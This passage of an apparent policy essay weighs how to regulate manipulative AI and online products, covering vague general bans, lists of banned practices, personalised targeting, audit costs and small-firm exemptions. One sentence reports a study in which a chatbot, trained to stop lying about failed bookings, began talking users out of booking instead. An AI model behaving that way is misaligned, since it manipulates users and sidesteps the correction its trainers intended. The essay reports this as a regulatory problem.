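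The best objection to the general bans is that they are vague. If philosophers cannot agree on what manipulation is, a company can hardly be sure that its product avoids it. CCIA warns that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. Lists of specific banned practices are clearer, but companies can get around them. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues stopped a chatbot from lying about failed bookings, further training led it to talk people out of booking instead.

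A list of banned practices backed by a general rule is probably the best compromise, provided regulators publish examples of what the general rule covers. Personalisation makes even this hard to enforce. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that courts usually ask how a reasonable person would react to an advertisement, whereas a company may now aim one at a particular person at a particular moment. The company may not be able to reconstruct later what each person saw. Requiring companies to keep records of this would make the other rules easier to enforce, but the records would create a privacy risk.

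Regulation can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. An audit costing €1 million is trivial for a company with revenue of €100 billion, but takes a fifth of the revenue of a company with €5 million. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated because websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers.

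Exempting small companies would reduce this problem but leave a large gap. Some of the most serious allegations concern Character.AI, which had millions of users but was losing money. Matching the audit to the risk would make more sense. A small companion app would have to test a few hundred conversations, while a platform the size of TikTok would have to run experiments lasting months.
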